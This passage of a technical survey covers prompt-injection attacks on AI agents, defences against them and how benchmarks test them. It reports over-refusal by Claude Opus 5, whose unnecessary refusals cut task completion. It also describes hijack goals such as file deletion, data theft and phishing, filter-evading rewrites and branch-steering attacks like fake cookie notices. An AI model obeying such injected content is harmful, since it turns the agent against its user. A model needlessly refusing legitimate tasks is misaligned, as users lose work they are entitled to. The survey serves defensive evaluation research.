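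SecPO and RAISED thus both aim for a model that responds to injected content as the original model would have responded without the injection. On Gemma, RAISED reduced the AgentDojo attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, while user task completion in clean runs fell by only one percentage point, to 83.5%. In AgentDyn, where tasks depend more on what the agent reads, the RAISED-trained model completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 61.7% before training and 45.6% after training with Meta-SecAlign's method.

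The 1.0% comes from fixed attacks only. Meta-SecAlign looked almost as good on fixed attacks before an adaptive attacker broke it, so RAISED's figure is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker. Dhouib and colleagues found that the older method caused a large drop in completed AgentDyn tasks on Gemma, but Chen and colleagues found a small rise on the larger Qwen model. The stronger model may be better at telling guidance from attack, though neither study tested this.

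### Detectors for content and checks on actions

A detector is a classifier that reads incoming content and flags likely injections. The program can then delete the suspicious passage, withhold the whole item or stop the task. Some detectors are small and fast, while others are full language models, which can recognise subtler attacks but take longer and cost more.

Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini show how much the choice of attack matters. DRIFT is included for comparison. It mainly restricts actions but also uses a language model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's task.

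| Defence | Attack success rate, standard injection | Attack success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (mainly restricts actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Six rounds of rewriting is a modest effort, so a more persistent attacker could probably get past the filters more often. The filters flag text that resembles a command, but an attacker can rewrite an injection to read like an ordinary record. Choi and colleagues' false data got past a detector for the same reason.

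Filters also remove content the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of user tasks completed in clean runs by a quarter to a half on every model. Dhouib and colleagues found a similar problem with Meta's detector PromptGuard 2, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1% but also reduced the share of user tasks completed in attacked runs from 64.0% to 42.9%. Measuring only attack success would miss this loss, so how often a detector flags harmless content matters as much as how many attacks it catches.

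A second kind of classifier can check whether the action the model proposes is dangerous, or whether it serves the user's request. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and compares the actions. If the agent proposes the same action both times, the content it read probably prompted that action. Such checks don't depend on recognising the injection, so just rewording it won't necessarily defeat them.

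Classifiers that check an agent's actions are harder to apply when the agent works by clicking. A request to send an email names its recipient, but a click is just a pair of coordinates. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The classifier therefore has to look at the screen, and the attacker may control part of it. Checking actions also helps less when the harmful action is of the kind the user requested, such as paying a bill whose payee the attacker has changed.

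Several layers of defence can work much better than one if the added layers are effective. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards barely reduced the rate, so adding a second layer does not guarantee much more protection.

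### Separating planning from observation

The defences described so far let the model read the injection and then try to limit its effect. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models instead. A planner decides what to do without seeing any untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that cannot make those decisions.

CaMeL follows this design. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request alone, leaving gaps for facts it does not yet know, such as an address in an email. The quarantined model supplies those facts, and ordinary software runs the program. An injection may cause the quarantined model to supply a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program because the planner has already written it. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion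 the most on four of the five models.

This arrangement seems impossible for an agent that has to look at the screen before each action. Without looking, the planner can't know where a button will be, whether the browser is already open or whether a cookie notice will cover the page, so it seems to have no basis for choosing the next action. If it does look, it reads whatever an attacker has put there. The arrangement is easier to apply to tool-calling agents because their tools have names and return information in predictable forms.

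Foerster and colleagues observed that, although screens vary endlessly, the situations that affect the next step are fairly predictable, such as whether a cookie notice or the login page has appeared. A planner can therefore write instructions for each case in advance, without ever receiving information about which one occurred.

CaMeL-NOVA builds the plan from a repeated pattern of observing, verifying and acting. Suppose the user wants the agent to look something up on a website. First, the quarantined model describes the screen. Another model then answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the description mentions a cookie notice. If the answer is yes, the software follows the branch for closing the notice, in which the quarantined model finds the right button and returns its coordinates, and the software clicks there. If the answer is no, the software moves on to the branch for the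 search box. The planner wrote all of these branches before the agent first looked at the screen.

Plans of this kind are long, averaging 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with 5, 4 and 52 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. To make such plans manageable, Foerster and colleagues put common routines, such as handling cookie notices and recovering from failed clicks, into the planner's standing instructions. The full version completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 for a simpler version without the pattern or the routines.

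Under this guarantee, called control flow integrity, the planner alone fixes which actions the program contains, their order and the conditions for each. If the plan has no step for sending an email, nothing on the screen can make the agent send one. This holds for any wording of the injection, including new ones, whereas training and detectors cannot ensure that every wording fails.

The guarantee doesn't cover the information that the quarantined model returns. A false answer can't add a new branch to the plan, but it can make the agent take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. In another, small changes to the pixels of an advertisement made the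 quarantined model return the wrong coordinates.

One extra check compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's code, and a second asked an independent model for its opinion. The code check stopped the fake cookie notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. The second check had difficulty blocking fake notices without also blocking legitimate ones, and the pixel attack got past it.

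Branch steering is a much weaker attack than an ordinary injection, because the attacker can use only actions that the plan already contains and has to predict roughly what the plan looks like. One false answer may be enough to steer a generic routine, but redirecting a transfer of funds would take several that are consistent with each other. Still, an agent that can browse the web and fill in forms has plenty of legitimate actions for an attacker to misuse, and the attack may continue after the agent reaches a malicious site.

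The design also greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, by more than the headline figure suggests. Foerster and colleagues report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on the original OSWorld. An ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 15 steps, had completed 109 of the tasks that OSWorld scores automatically. With the planner isolated, the agent completed 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on its first attempt. A user would get the higher figure only with a way to pick the right plan out of five, which the researchers have not built.

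The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, needs the same correction. The isolated version completed 29.0% of tasks within three attempts, but only about 22% on its first, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary version in one attempt. The isolated design used 1.9 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as the undefended agent. A related design, which consults the planner again at every step while hiding the content from it, used nearly 30 times as many.

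Better planners should narrow the gap, and Foerster and colleagues found that results depended far more on the planner than on the model reading the screen. Longer tasks will probably widen it. For the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, the plan would need a branch for each way a new email might change the claim. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planner can't write the plan, because it isn't allowed to read the list. Separation therefore protects best on tasks that the user has specified well, and other defences also do best on those tasks.

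### Narrow permissions and user approval

A developer can also accept that injections will sometimes take over the model, and limit what it can then do. A program outside the model checks each proposed action against a set of rules. Unlike a classifier, the program always gives the same result for the same action, regardless of the model's reasons for proposing it.

Rules on tool calls block more harmful calls when they are more specific. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 harmful variants of tool calls and checked how many each kind of rule would let through. A list of permitted tools let through 27, because an attacker can misuse a permitted tool. Simple checks on details such as the recipient or file name let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. Rules that tied each permission to the task let through only one.

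They also tested the task-specific rules with two small Qwen models acting as agents, with 156 attacked runs for each model. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, and the rules let it through in 1.3% and 7.7% of all runs. The remaining harm came from actions the rules allowed, such as putting a false statement in a report that the agent had permission to write, or a malicious link in an email that it had permission to send. Stricter checks on recipients and file names would not prevent either.

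Rules like these are easy to write for an agent that calls a tool named "send email" but much harder for one that works by clicking, which is why Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's original rules on data. A developer can apply rules to the requests that a browser sends to websites, whatever click caused them, but desktop programs have no equivalent place to intervene. For desktop agents, the practical limits are usually broader ones on accounts, files and network access.

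Asking the user to approve important actions handles cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It depends on users knowing what they are approving, which they did not in Choi and colleagues' attacks. It also depends on their attention. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests and faces a fully compromised model that keeps asking. With no rules to back up the reviewer, the model obtained approval for a severe action in 92.6% of simulated runs, even when the reviewer never tired. The chance of catching all of 25 such requests is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, which nearly matches the simulated result. When the simulation included fatigue, the model always succeeded.

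The 90% and the effect of fatigue were both assumptions, so these figures are not measurements of real users. But whatever the exact rate, any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes will eventually approve something harmful if the agent can ask without limit. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on requests per task, after which the program refuses automatically. Fewer requests would also make users less likely to click "approve" out of habit.

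### Near-zero attack rates and the case for doubt

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, though some 2026 results seem to contradict this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also says that, in its agent safety tests, the model improved most over its predecessor in resisting injections, across coding, computer use and browsing.

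The zero rate holds only with Auto Mode, a product feature that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. According to The Decoder, the rate without Auto Mode is 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic's result is good evidence that a strong model with these two added layers can stop the attacks in a demanding set of tests. OpenAI's claim covered every attack that anyone might devise, so no number of test scenarios can settle it.

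Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Agents in real products have also continued to fail. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's own benchmark, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

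Chen and colleagues do not think prompt injection is solved, partly because some secure models refuse too many legitimate tasks. In clean runs, Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's user tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B with no defence. The researchers read through the runs and found that unnecessary refusals explained much of Opus 5's lower score. They also expect attackers to rely less on commands and more on misleading information. People fall for this too, and it is hard even to specify how a well-behaved agent should respond to it.

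Researchers disagree more sharply about where to put their effort. Foerster and colleagues regard defences that depend on recognising attacks as fragile, and prefer a structure that rules out a whole class of attacks. Chen and colleagues reply that a trained model can be very robust by itself, and that sandboxes have failed too, although people believed they were secure. For computer-use agents, the evidence currently favours using both approaches where the task allows. Separation offers the only guarantee here that holds for every wording of an injection, but it keeps only 28.4% of the original performance on a first attempt, which few users would accept for everyday work. Most agents will therefore keep reading untrusted content and deciding what to do in the same context, and developers will be able to measure how well they resist injections but not prove that they are secure.

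## Building the test: the attacker's powers, the environment and the tasks

Before running any attack, a tester decides what the attacker knows and where the attacker can write, which computer or website to simulate, and which user tasks and attacker goals to include. Security researchers call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model.

### What the attacker can write to and know

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the powers of an ordinary user on someone else's website. It tests web agents on private copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a Reddit-style forum. The attacker can report a problem on GitLab or write posts and comments, but can't change a page's layout, create a pop-up, edit other people's comments or see inside the agent.

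They chose these limits because earlier tests had often let the attacker control a whole page. Someone who controls a shop's checkout page can already collect customers' card numbers without hijacking an agent.

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, similarly let the attacker of a computer-use agent write only forum comments, chat messages and shared files. They argue that tests that rely on banners and pop-ups, including *DoomArena*, give the attacker unrealistic control over pages. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, assume that the attacker buys advertising space. Most attackers could afford an advertisement, but the ones in *DoomArena* contain instructions hidden in the page's code, and a careful advertising network might remove those instructions. The pop-up results therefore apply mainly to sites that let advertisers supply their own code.

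The attacker's knowledge of the user's task also affects the results. In the main version of WASP, the injection refers to that task, as if the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When Evtimov and colleagues replaced this reference with generic wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to follow the injection in 32% of cases, down from 50%, and GPT-4o in 7%, down from 23%.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that side information about the system or the victim, such as the user's name, helped attacks only marginally. An attacker who knows the user's task can present the attacker goal as a step in it, but a name doesn't help with that.

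The attacker in RedTeamCUA doesn't know the user's request but can guess it from the page. For example, an agent reading a forum post about a software package has probably been asked to install it. The injections also name exact files, such as contacts.csv, because an attack that told the agent to delete an unspecified file would be hard to score. Liao and colleagues argue that real attackers could guess common file names. That is plausible, but their attack success rates are for an attacker who has guessed the task correctly and, in most of the file attacks, the file too.

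An attacker can also be too powerful for the test to be informative. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a DoomArena test in which the attacker could read the whole conversation and delete records the agent needed. The agent often couldn't finish the user task with any defence, so utility in attacked runs fell to about zero for all of them. The researchers had to compare the defences on utility in clean runs instead.

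### Simulated and live computers

AgentDojo has the simplest kind of environment. Its inbox, calendar and cloud drive are data inside a program, and the agent calls tools to read or change them. Runs need few resources and are easy to check, but the test has no screen, so it can't measure how an agent handles a pop-up. *INFUSE* (2026) also notes that AgentDojo covers a fixed set of tasks, not arbitrary work on a computer.

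OSWorld provides a full desktop in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so a harmful command can damage the virtual machine but not the tester's own computer. However, the desktop's browser can open the live web, where a hijacked agent might harm real people. Private copies of websites avoid this problem but usually don't include a desktop.

Liao and colleagues connected OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop to private copies of three web services: a forum, the chat service RocketChat, and OwnCloud, which stores and shares files. This let them test attacks that cross between the web services and the desktop, such as a forum comment that leads the agent to delete a file on the desktop.

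The tester also has to reset the environment between runs. An attacked run may leave files missing or settings changed, which would carry over to the next run. With a virtual machine, the tester can save a snapshot and restore it before each run. In RedTeamCUA, scripts then write the injection into the website's database or upload a file containing it, so every run of a case has the same text in the same place.

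*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to more than 50 simulated environments, including imitations of Gmail and PayPal. Each environment can return to any saved state, and setup scripts fill the accounts with data suited to an invented user.

In *LivePI*, by contrast, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent, OpenClaw, with live email and chat accounts that they controlled and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Injections in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases on each of the five models they tested. When they looked into why, they found that OpenClaw gave messages from other group members the "user" role, which could lead the model to treat a stranger's message as its user's request.

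A test on a simulated chat service could easily have missed this fault, because the tester would have written the code that labels the messages. But live services are probably harder to reset to exactly the same state, which makes small differences between runs harder to interpret.

### Planting an injection with DoomArena

DoomArena adds attacks to existing benchmarks and has no tasks of its own. Many agent benchmarks share two functions. "Reset" starts a new run and returns the agent's first view of the environment, and "step" carries out an action and returns the next view. Boisvert and colleagues wrap both functions in a program they call an attack gateway, which the tester uses in place of the original environment.

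The tester first writes a short configuration with three entries: the component the attacker controls, the attack to use, and a check that decides whether it has succeeded. A run then works as follows:

1. The testing program calls "reset". The gateway restores the benchmark's usual starting state and can plant an injection there.
2. The agent receives its first view and chooses an action.
3. The gateway passes the action to the benchmark. Before returning the next view, it can insert more of the attacker's content, such as a false product review.
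4. The check examines the environment, for example to see whether the browser has opened the attacker's address.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends. For OSWorld, the researchers outline a gateway that plants content in files on the simulated desktop, where an agent may find it while working with the user's files. The gateway replaces OSWorld's own environment, so the tester can keep the same agent and user tasks, and the injection can be the only difference between a clean run and an attacked run.

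This gateway shows how to plant an injection, but the published experiments cover only web browsing and customer service, so they don't measure how well agents resist injections planted through it. Liao and colleagues describe DoomArena's OSWorld version as limited to pop-ups, which doesn't match the sketch. The released software may have differed from the paper.

With the gateway in place, a tester can switch threat models by changing a few lines. Boisvert and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a customer-service agent. The attack success rate was 2.7% when the attacker was the customer and 39.1% when the attacker controlled a product catalogue that the agent consulted.

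This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's position. According to the full results, the first figure comes from 50 airline tasks and the second from 115 retail tasks, and the two tests used different attacker goals and agent designs. The ranking of models is more informative. GPT-4o's rates were 29.3% and 34.8%, so Claude was much safer than GPT-4o in the first test and slightly less safe in the second.

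### Crossing user tasks with attacker goals

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, divided among four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
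| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Crossing them prevents a difficult attacker goal from appearing only alongside easy user tasks. It also produces many cases from a few goals and tasks. But the 629 cases share 27 goals, so they provide less evidence than 629 unrelated attacks would. Running the user tasks without an injection gives the clean runs.

The injection has to be somewhere the agent will look. AgentDojo therefore marks places in the environment's data where an injection can go, and lists the tool calls needed to complete each user task. The tester can use this list to choose a place the agent should read while doing the task.

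WASP is smaller, with 84 cases that combine 21 attacker goals with two user tasks on each site and two ways of writing the injection. Evtimov and colleagues chose goals that would do real harm, such as deleting a project or giving a stranger access to it, and checked by hand that each was possible on the site. They objected to tests in which the agent only has to print a harmless phrase, because success there doesn't show that an attacker could do damage.

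They also made the user tasks easy on purpose, such as adding a thumbs-up to a reported problem. One version of GPT-4o completed 82% of these tasks while under attack. Without attacks, it completed only 19% of an older benchmark's tasks on the same two sites. When tasks are easy, a failure is more likely to be caused by the attack, but the results are weak evidence about long jobs.

The attacker's goals were harder. Agents often started on them but finished at most 17%. This protection, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence", weakens as agents become more capable.

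A tester can't always use every combination of injection location, attack technique and attacker goal, because some make no sense. LivePI has seven locations, 12 techniques and five goals, which would give 420 cases, but only 169 were feasible. Email, local documents and public web posts have 50 cases each, the three chat services have five each, and links to code repositories have four.

This imbalance greatly affects the overall result. Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest of their five models. The rate would have been about 50% if each of the seven places had counted equally, because successful attacks were concentrated in the places with the fewest cases.

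### The US government's additions to AgentDojo

CAISI considered AgentDojo a good foundation but found that it left out some serious risks, so it added three kinds of attacker goal. One was the download-and-run attack described earlier. That attack needed a command line, which AgentDojo lacked, so CAISI's staff added a new environment with a Linux terminal inside a container, which keeps its programs apart from the rest of the machine. The other two goals were stealing user data in bulk and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's staff frequently got the agent to pursue all three kinds of goal.

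CAISI published the extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. This version also fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and connected the test to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the institute's British counterpart. The original AgentDojo has since adopted most of the bug fixes and the bulk-theft goals.

As a result, "AgentDojo" can now refer to several different tests. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents a version in which Workspace has 14 attacker goals instead of six. With the terminal added, Workspace has 42 user tasks and 15 goals, which make 630 possible pairs, one more than in the entire original test.

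The software that runs the test may also affect the results. GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 47.7% on AgentDojo's original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect version, with the same standard attack and without the terminal tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 7.3% and 8.5%. Revised tasks or Inspect's different way of running the agent could explain the gap for GPT-4o. A defence that seems to lower the attack success rate by 16 points may therefore have had no effect if the two figures come from different versions.

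### RedTeamCUA's 864 cases

Each of RedTeamCUA's nine user tasks requires the agent to find information on one of the three web services and then use it on the desktop. The agent might have to install a program, change a setting or download the files for a project.

The 24 attacker goals follow a standard division in computer security. Five breach confidentiality by sending a private file to the attacker. Fourteen breach integrity by deleting, altering or locking files, and five reduce availability, for example by filling the disk or stopping a service. Each pair of user task and attacker goal has four variants, because the user's request can be general or specific and the injection can be in ordinary language or computer code:

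9 user tasks × 24 attacker goals × 2 kinds of request × 2 kinds of injection = 864 cases

In the main 2025 results, the attack success rate was 66.2% for GPT-4o, 42.9% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator. Operator's rate rose to 30.9% when the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, so a single run would have given lower figures. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

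The averages also depend on the mix of goals, and a test with more theft goals would have made the same agents look safer. Attacks meant to steal a file through the forum or OwnCloud never succeeded, although agents often tried to carry them out. Deleting a file takes one command, whereas stealing one takes several steps that these agents could rarely finish.

### Starting the agent at the injection

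These results come from runs in which the agent started on the page containing the injection. In early trials, Liao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o often failed to reach that page. As in Rashidi's test of late injections, a simple attack success rate counts runs like these as failed attacks, so it combines two things:

attack success rate = share of runs that reach the injection × attack success rate among those runs

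Suppose one agent reaches the injection in 40% of runs and the attack succeeds in half of those runs, while another agent always reaches it and the attack succeeds in a quarter of runs. The overall attack success rates are 20% and 25%, so the first agent looks safer even though it is twice as likely to be hijacked once it reads the injection. To measure only how often attacks succeed after the agent reaches the injection, the researchers used prepared actions to open the page containing it before handing control to the agent.

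With this option, the test can't show how often an agent would find the injection by itself. It also removes whatever the agent would have read and done on the way, which could affect how it responds. The researchers had to adjust the user's requests because some agents left the page to check that it was the right one. They allowed only 10 steps per run, compared with 50 for runs from the beginning, so the shorter runs are weak evidence of whether an agent under attack would still finish the user's task.

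They compared the two starting points on 50 high-risk cases:

| Agent | Attack success rate, starting at the injection | Attack success rate, starting from the beginning | Cases in which the agent failed to navigate to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 4 of 50 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 94% | 42% | 11 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 15 of 50 |

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the agents' limited abilities. That fits 22 of the 25 attacks that no longer worked on Claude, which failed to reach the injection in 15 cases and failed to complete the attacker's goal in seven more. The explanation fits Operator less well. With a user who approved everything, Operator got lost or failed to finish in 13 cases but ignored the injection in 16. With its normal safeguards, a safety check stopped it in 30 cases.

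The researchers also chose these 50 cases because the attacks had worked best when agents started at the injection, which probably inflates the first column. That column is therefore not a reliable forecast of what will happen once agents can navigate well.

In later runs from the beginning of the task, agents navigated better. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach the injection in only two of 46 cases, and the attack succeeded in 38 (83%). Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in all 50 cases, recognised the attack in 25 and carried out the attacker's goal in the other 25. For agents this capable, starting at the injection makes little difference on tasks this short, though it may still be useful on tasks that take hours.

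## Deciding which tasks carry an injection: rates, random draws and seeds

After preparing the environment, user tasks and attacker goals, a tester has to decide which runs will contain an injection. The tester can attack every task, combine every task with every attack, run each task both with and without an injection, or attack only a random sample of tasks. Published tests often mix these designs. The choice determines how many runs the test needs and which comparisons are fair.

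### Attacking every task

Attacking every task in a set gives the most data on how often attacks succeed. But measuring how much the injections interfere with the user's work also requires clean runs for comparison.

Boisvert and colleagues placed malicious banner advertisements in all 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit, and an agent running on GPT-4o completed 11.4% of the user tasks. When they ran the tasks without an attack, the agent completed 21.2%. The comparison shows that the banners lowered the completion rate by about ten percentage points and that most of the failures would have happened anyway.

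### Crossing tasks with attacks

AgentDojo crosses user tasks with attacker goals, as described earlier, and testers can cross other features in the same way. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) crosses two tasks, two models, three voices for the injected text and two ways of tagging it, and repeats each of the 24 combinations 50 times, always in a new container:

2 tasks × 2 models × 3 voices × 2 tag settings × 50 runs = 1,200 runs

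*INFUSE*, which tests agents that work through a command line, spreads its runs much more widely. It has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, which make up to 2,240 combinations for each model, and the researchers ran each combination only once. A single run shows only whether the attack worked that time, so *INFUSE* is better suited to averages over many tasks and attacks than to conclusions about any one combination. Fifty repeats give a fairly precise success rate for each combination, but the study that used them covered only two tasks.

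A full crossing soon becomes expensive. Chen and colleagues, who developed the SecPO training method, used a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs. Their adaptive attacker could try up to 800 injections on each pair, and each try was a complete agent run, so attacking every pair could have taken 759,200 runs. They used 80 pairs instead, made up of three smaller crossings:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
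|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Travel | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Workspace | 8 | 6 | 48 |

An earlier study had used the same 80 pairs, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. But the list doesn't look like a random sample, because it leaves out Banking and, for Workspace, takes the first eight user tasks and the first six goals. The 8.8% attack success rate reported for SecPO applies only to those 80 pairs, and the rate for all 949 could be noticeably different.

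### Running each task clean and attacked

*INFUSE* also uses a paired design, in which each task has a clean run and attacked runs. Because a task's difficulty is the same in both conditions, it cancels out of the comparison.

Pairing clean and attacked runs can reveal harm that the attack success rate misses. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% in clean runs to 52.6% in attacked runs. Most of that 22.4-point drop must come from runs in which the agent was not compromised but still failed the task, for example because it became distracted or gave up.

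The effect of the attacks varied by task. Averaged over the models, completion of a task about setting up software dependencies fell from 66.7% in clean runs to 27.3% in attacked runs, while completion of an image-processing task rose from 77.8% to 84.3%. Injections are unlikely to help with image processing. Each of the 18 models made only one clean run per task, so one more success would have raised the clean figure by 5.6 points, nearly enough to close the gap.

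Paired tests often include few clean runs. *INFUSE* has 26,220 attacked runs without defences, but only 720 clean runs, or 40 per model. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which also has a set of 40 clean runs, notes that a single changed outcome moves the clean completion rate by 2.5 points. GPT-5 completed 92.5% of the *INFUSE* tasks in clean runs and 94.3% in attacked runs, a difference of 1.8 points, which is less than the effect of one changed outcome in the clean runs.

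Pairing also requires both a clean run and an attacked run in every pair. The mean completion rate in *INFUSE* fell from 63.2% in clean runs to 51.3% in attacked runs, a loss of 11.9 points. But the attacked mean includes Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic retired before the researchers could do its clean runs. Without that model, the attacked mean is 52.7% and the loss is 10.5 points.

### Attacking a random sample

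A random sample needs fewer runs than pairing every attack with every task, and it still represents the whole pool. In *AGENTANTIBODY*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) used random sampling to test a defence that builds up a memory of attack patterns as it works. Four of their nine simulated agents came from AgentDojo, three from AgentDyn and two from their own benchmark. Each agent faced 80 attacked cases mixed with 15 clean tasks (20 on their own benchmark). Where a pool had more cases than they needed, they drew a random sample and shuffled it once, so every defence faced the same cases in the same order.

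This defence learns from each attack, so the number of attacks matters more than usual. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its attack success rate was 35.0% after the first five attacks and 6.1% after all 80. A longer test would have favoured it over defences that don't learn, so Weng and colleagues fixed the number of attacks in advance.

Taking 80 attacks for every agent also changes how much each environment counts. A full crossing of the original AgentDojo gives Workspace more than twice the weight of Slack, but with 80 attacks from each, the two count equally. Both weightings are valid, but their averages aren't directly comparable.

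A sample can't include kinds of attack that are missing from the pool, however the tester draws it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, sorted the cases in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injection and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Even with all nine benchmarks combined, 13% of the possible pairings of categories had no test case.

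In task-level randomisation, the tester starts with one list of user tasks, sets an injection rate and randomly chooses which tasks will carry an injection. Weng and colleagues' sampling is close to this, but they drew the attacked cases and the clean tasks separately.

This design is less documented than the crossed and paired ones. No widely used prompt-injection benchmark seems to offer both an injection rate and a seed as settings. The closest published practice comes from tests of how agents cope with faulty tools:

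- *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) includes a configuration file with a seed and a probability for each type of fault. The chance of a timeout, for example, is 3% in the mild profile and 10% in the harsh one. The testing program logs every fault it introduces.
- *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether the call will fail, with the fault level set to either 0 or 0.2.
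- *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses six fault levels from 0 to 0.5, with a seeded schedule of faults.

These tests show that publishing a rate and seed is practical for agent tests. However, they inject faults, not attacks, and make a random draw at each tool call instead of once per task.

### What a random draw prevents

Suppose a tester plants injections in the tasks where it is easiest to do so and leaves the rest clean. Planting an injection is easier in a task that involves many pages and files, and such tasks are often harder for the agent. Say that, without any attacks, the agent would complete 60% of the tasks chosen for an injection and 80% of the others. Then even injections that have no effect would appear to lower the completion rate by 20 percentage points.

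The same mistake can hide damage. An agent might complete 80% of the easier tasks and 60% of the harder ones when there are no injections. If the injections go on the easier tasks and reduce their completion rate to 60%, both groups have the same rate and the injections look harmless.

A random draw prevents this by giving every task the same chance of carrying an injection. For example, an agent might complete each of 100 tasks 80% of the time and each of another 100 tasks 60% of the time. If the tester draws 50 of the 200 tasks at random to carry injections, about 25 will come from each group. If the injections don't affect completion, the expected completion rate is 70% for both those 50 tasks and the other 150.

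The balance won't be perfect, as the number of harder tasks among the 50 will typically differ from 25 by about three. With 28 harder tasks, the harmless injections would seem to lower performance by 1.6 points, far less than 20. Unlike matching tasks by hand, the draw also tends to balance differences the tester doesn't know about, such as a confusingly worded request.

An uneven assignment doesn't always do much harm. In *INFUSE*, some tasks had 314 attacked runs and others up to 742, partly because not every attack fitted every task. The first 20 tasks supplied 55% of the attacked runs and were harder, with a clean completion rate of about 56%, compared with 71% for the other 20. But giving those first 20 tasks the same 55% weight in the clean average lowers it by less than a point, so this imbalance explains very little of the 10.5-point loss. It could matter more for individual models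 such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had only 94 attacked runs when most models had at least 1,599.

The tester also has to keep each task in the group it was randomly assigned to. If the tester discards attacked runs in which the agent never met the injection, the remaining runs may differ from the discarded ones. When Boisvert and colleagues combined two attacks on a customer-service agent, they left out the trials in which the conditions for both attacks never arose. GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks was 51.3% in the test of one of these attacks alone and 43.4% in the combined test, most likely because the filter left a harder set of tasks.

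A tester can still usefully report the attack success rate among runs that reached the injection. But a fair measure of how much injections interfere with the user's work compares all the tasks drawn for an injection with all the others.

The random draw usually also decides which injection each task gets, but not every injection suits every task. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that obeys this request has been hijacked if the user wanted a summary of the document, but is behaving correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A program that assigns injections without considering the user tasks could therefore count correct behaviour as a successful attack. The usual solution is to list the compatible pairs first and draw only from those, as *INFUSE* does when it matches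 attacks to the files and outputs that each task involves.

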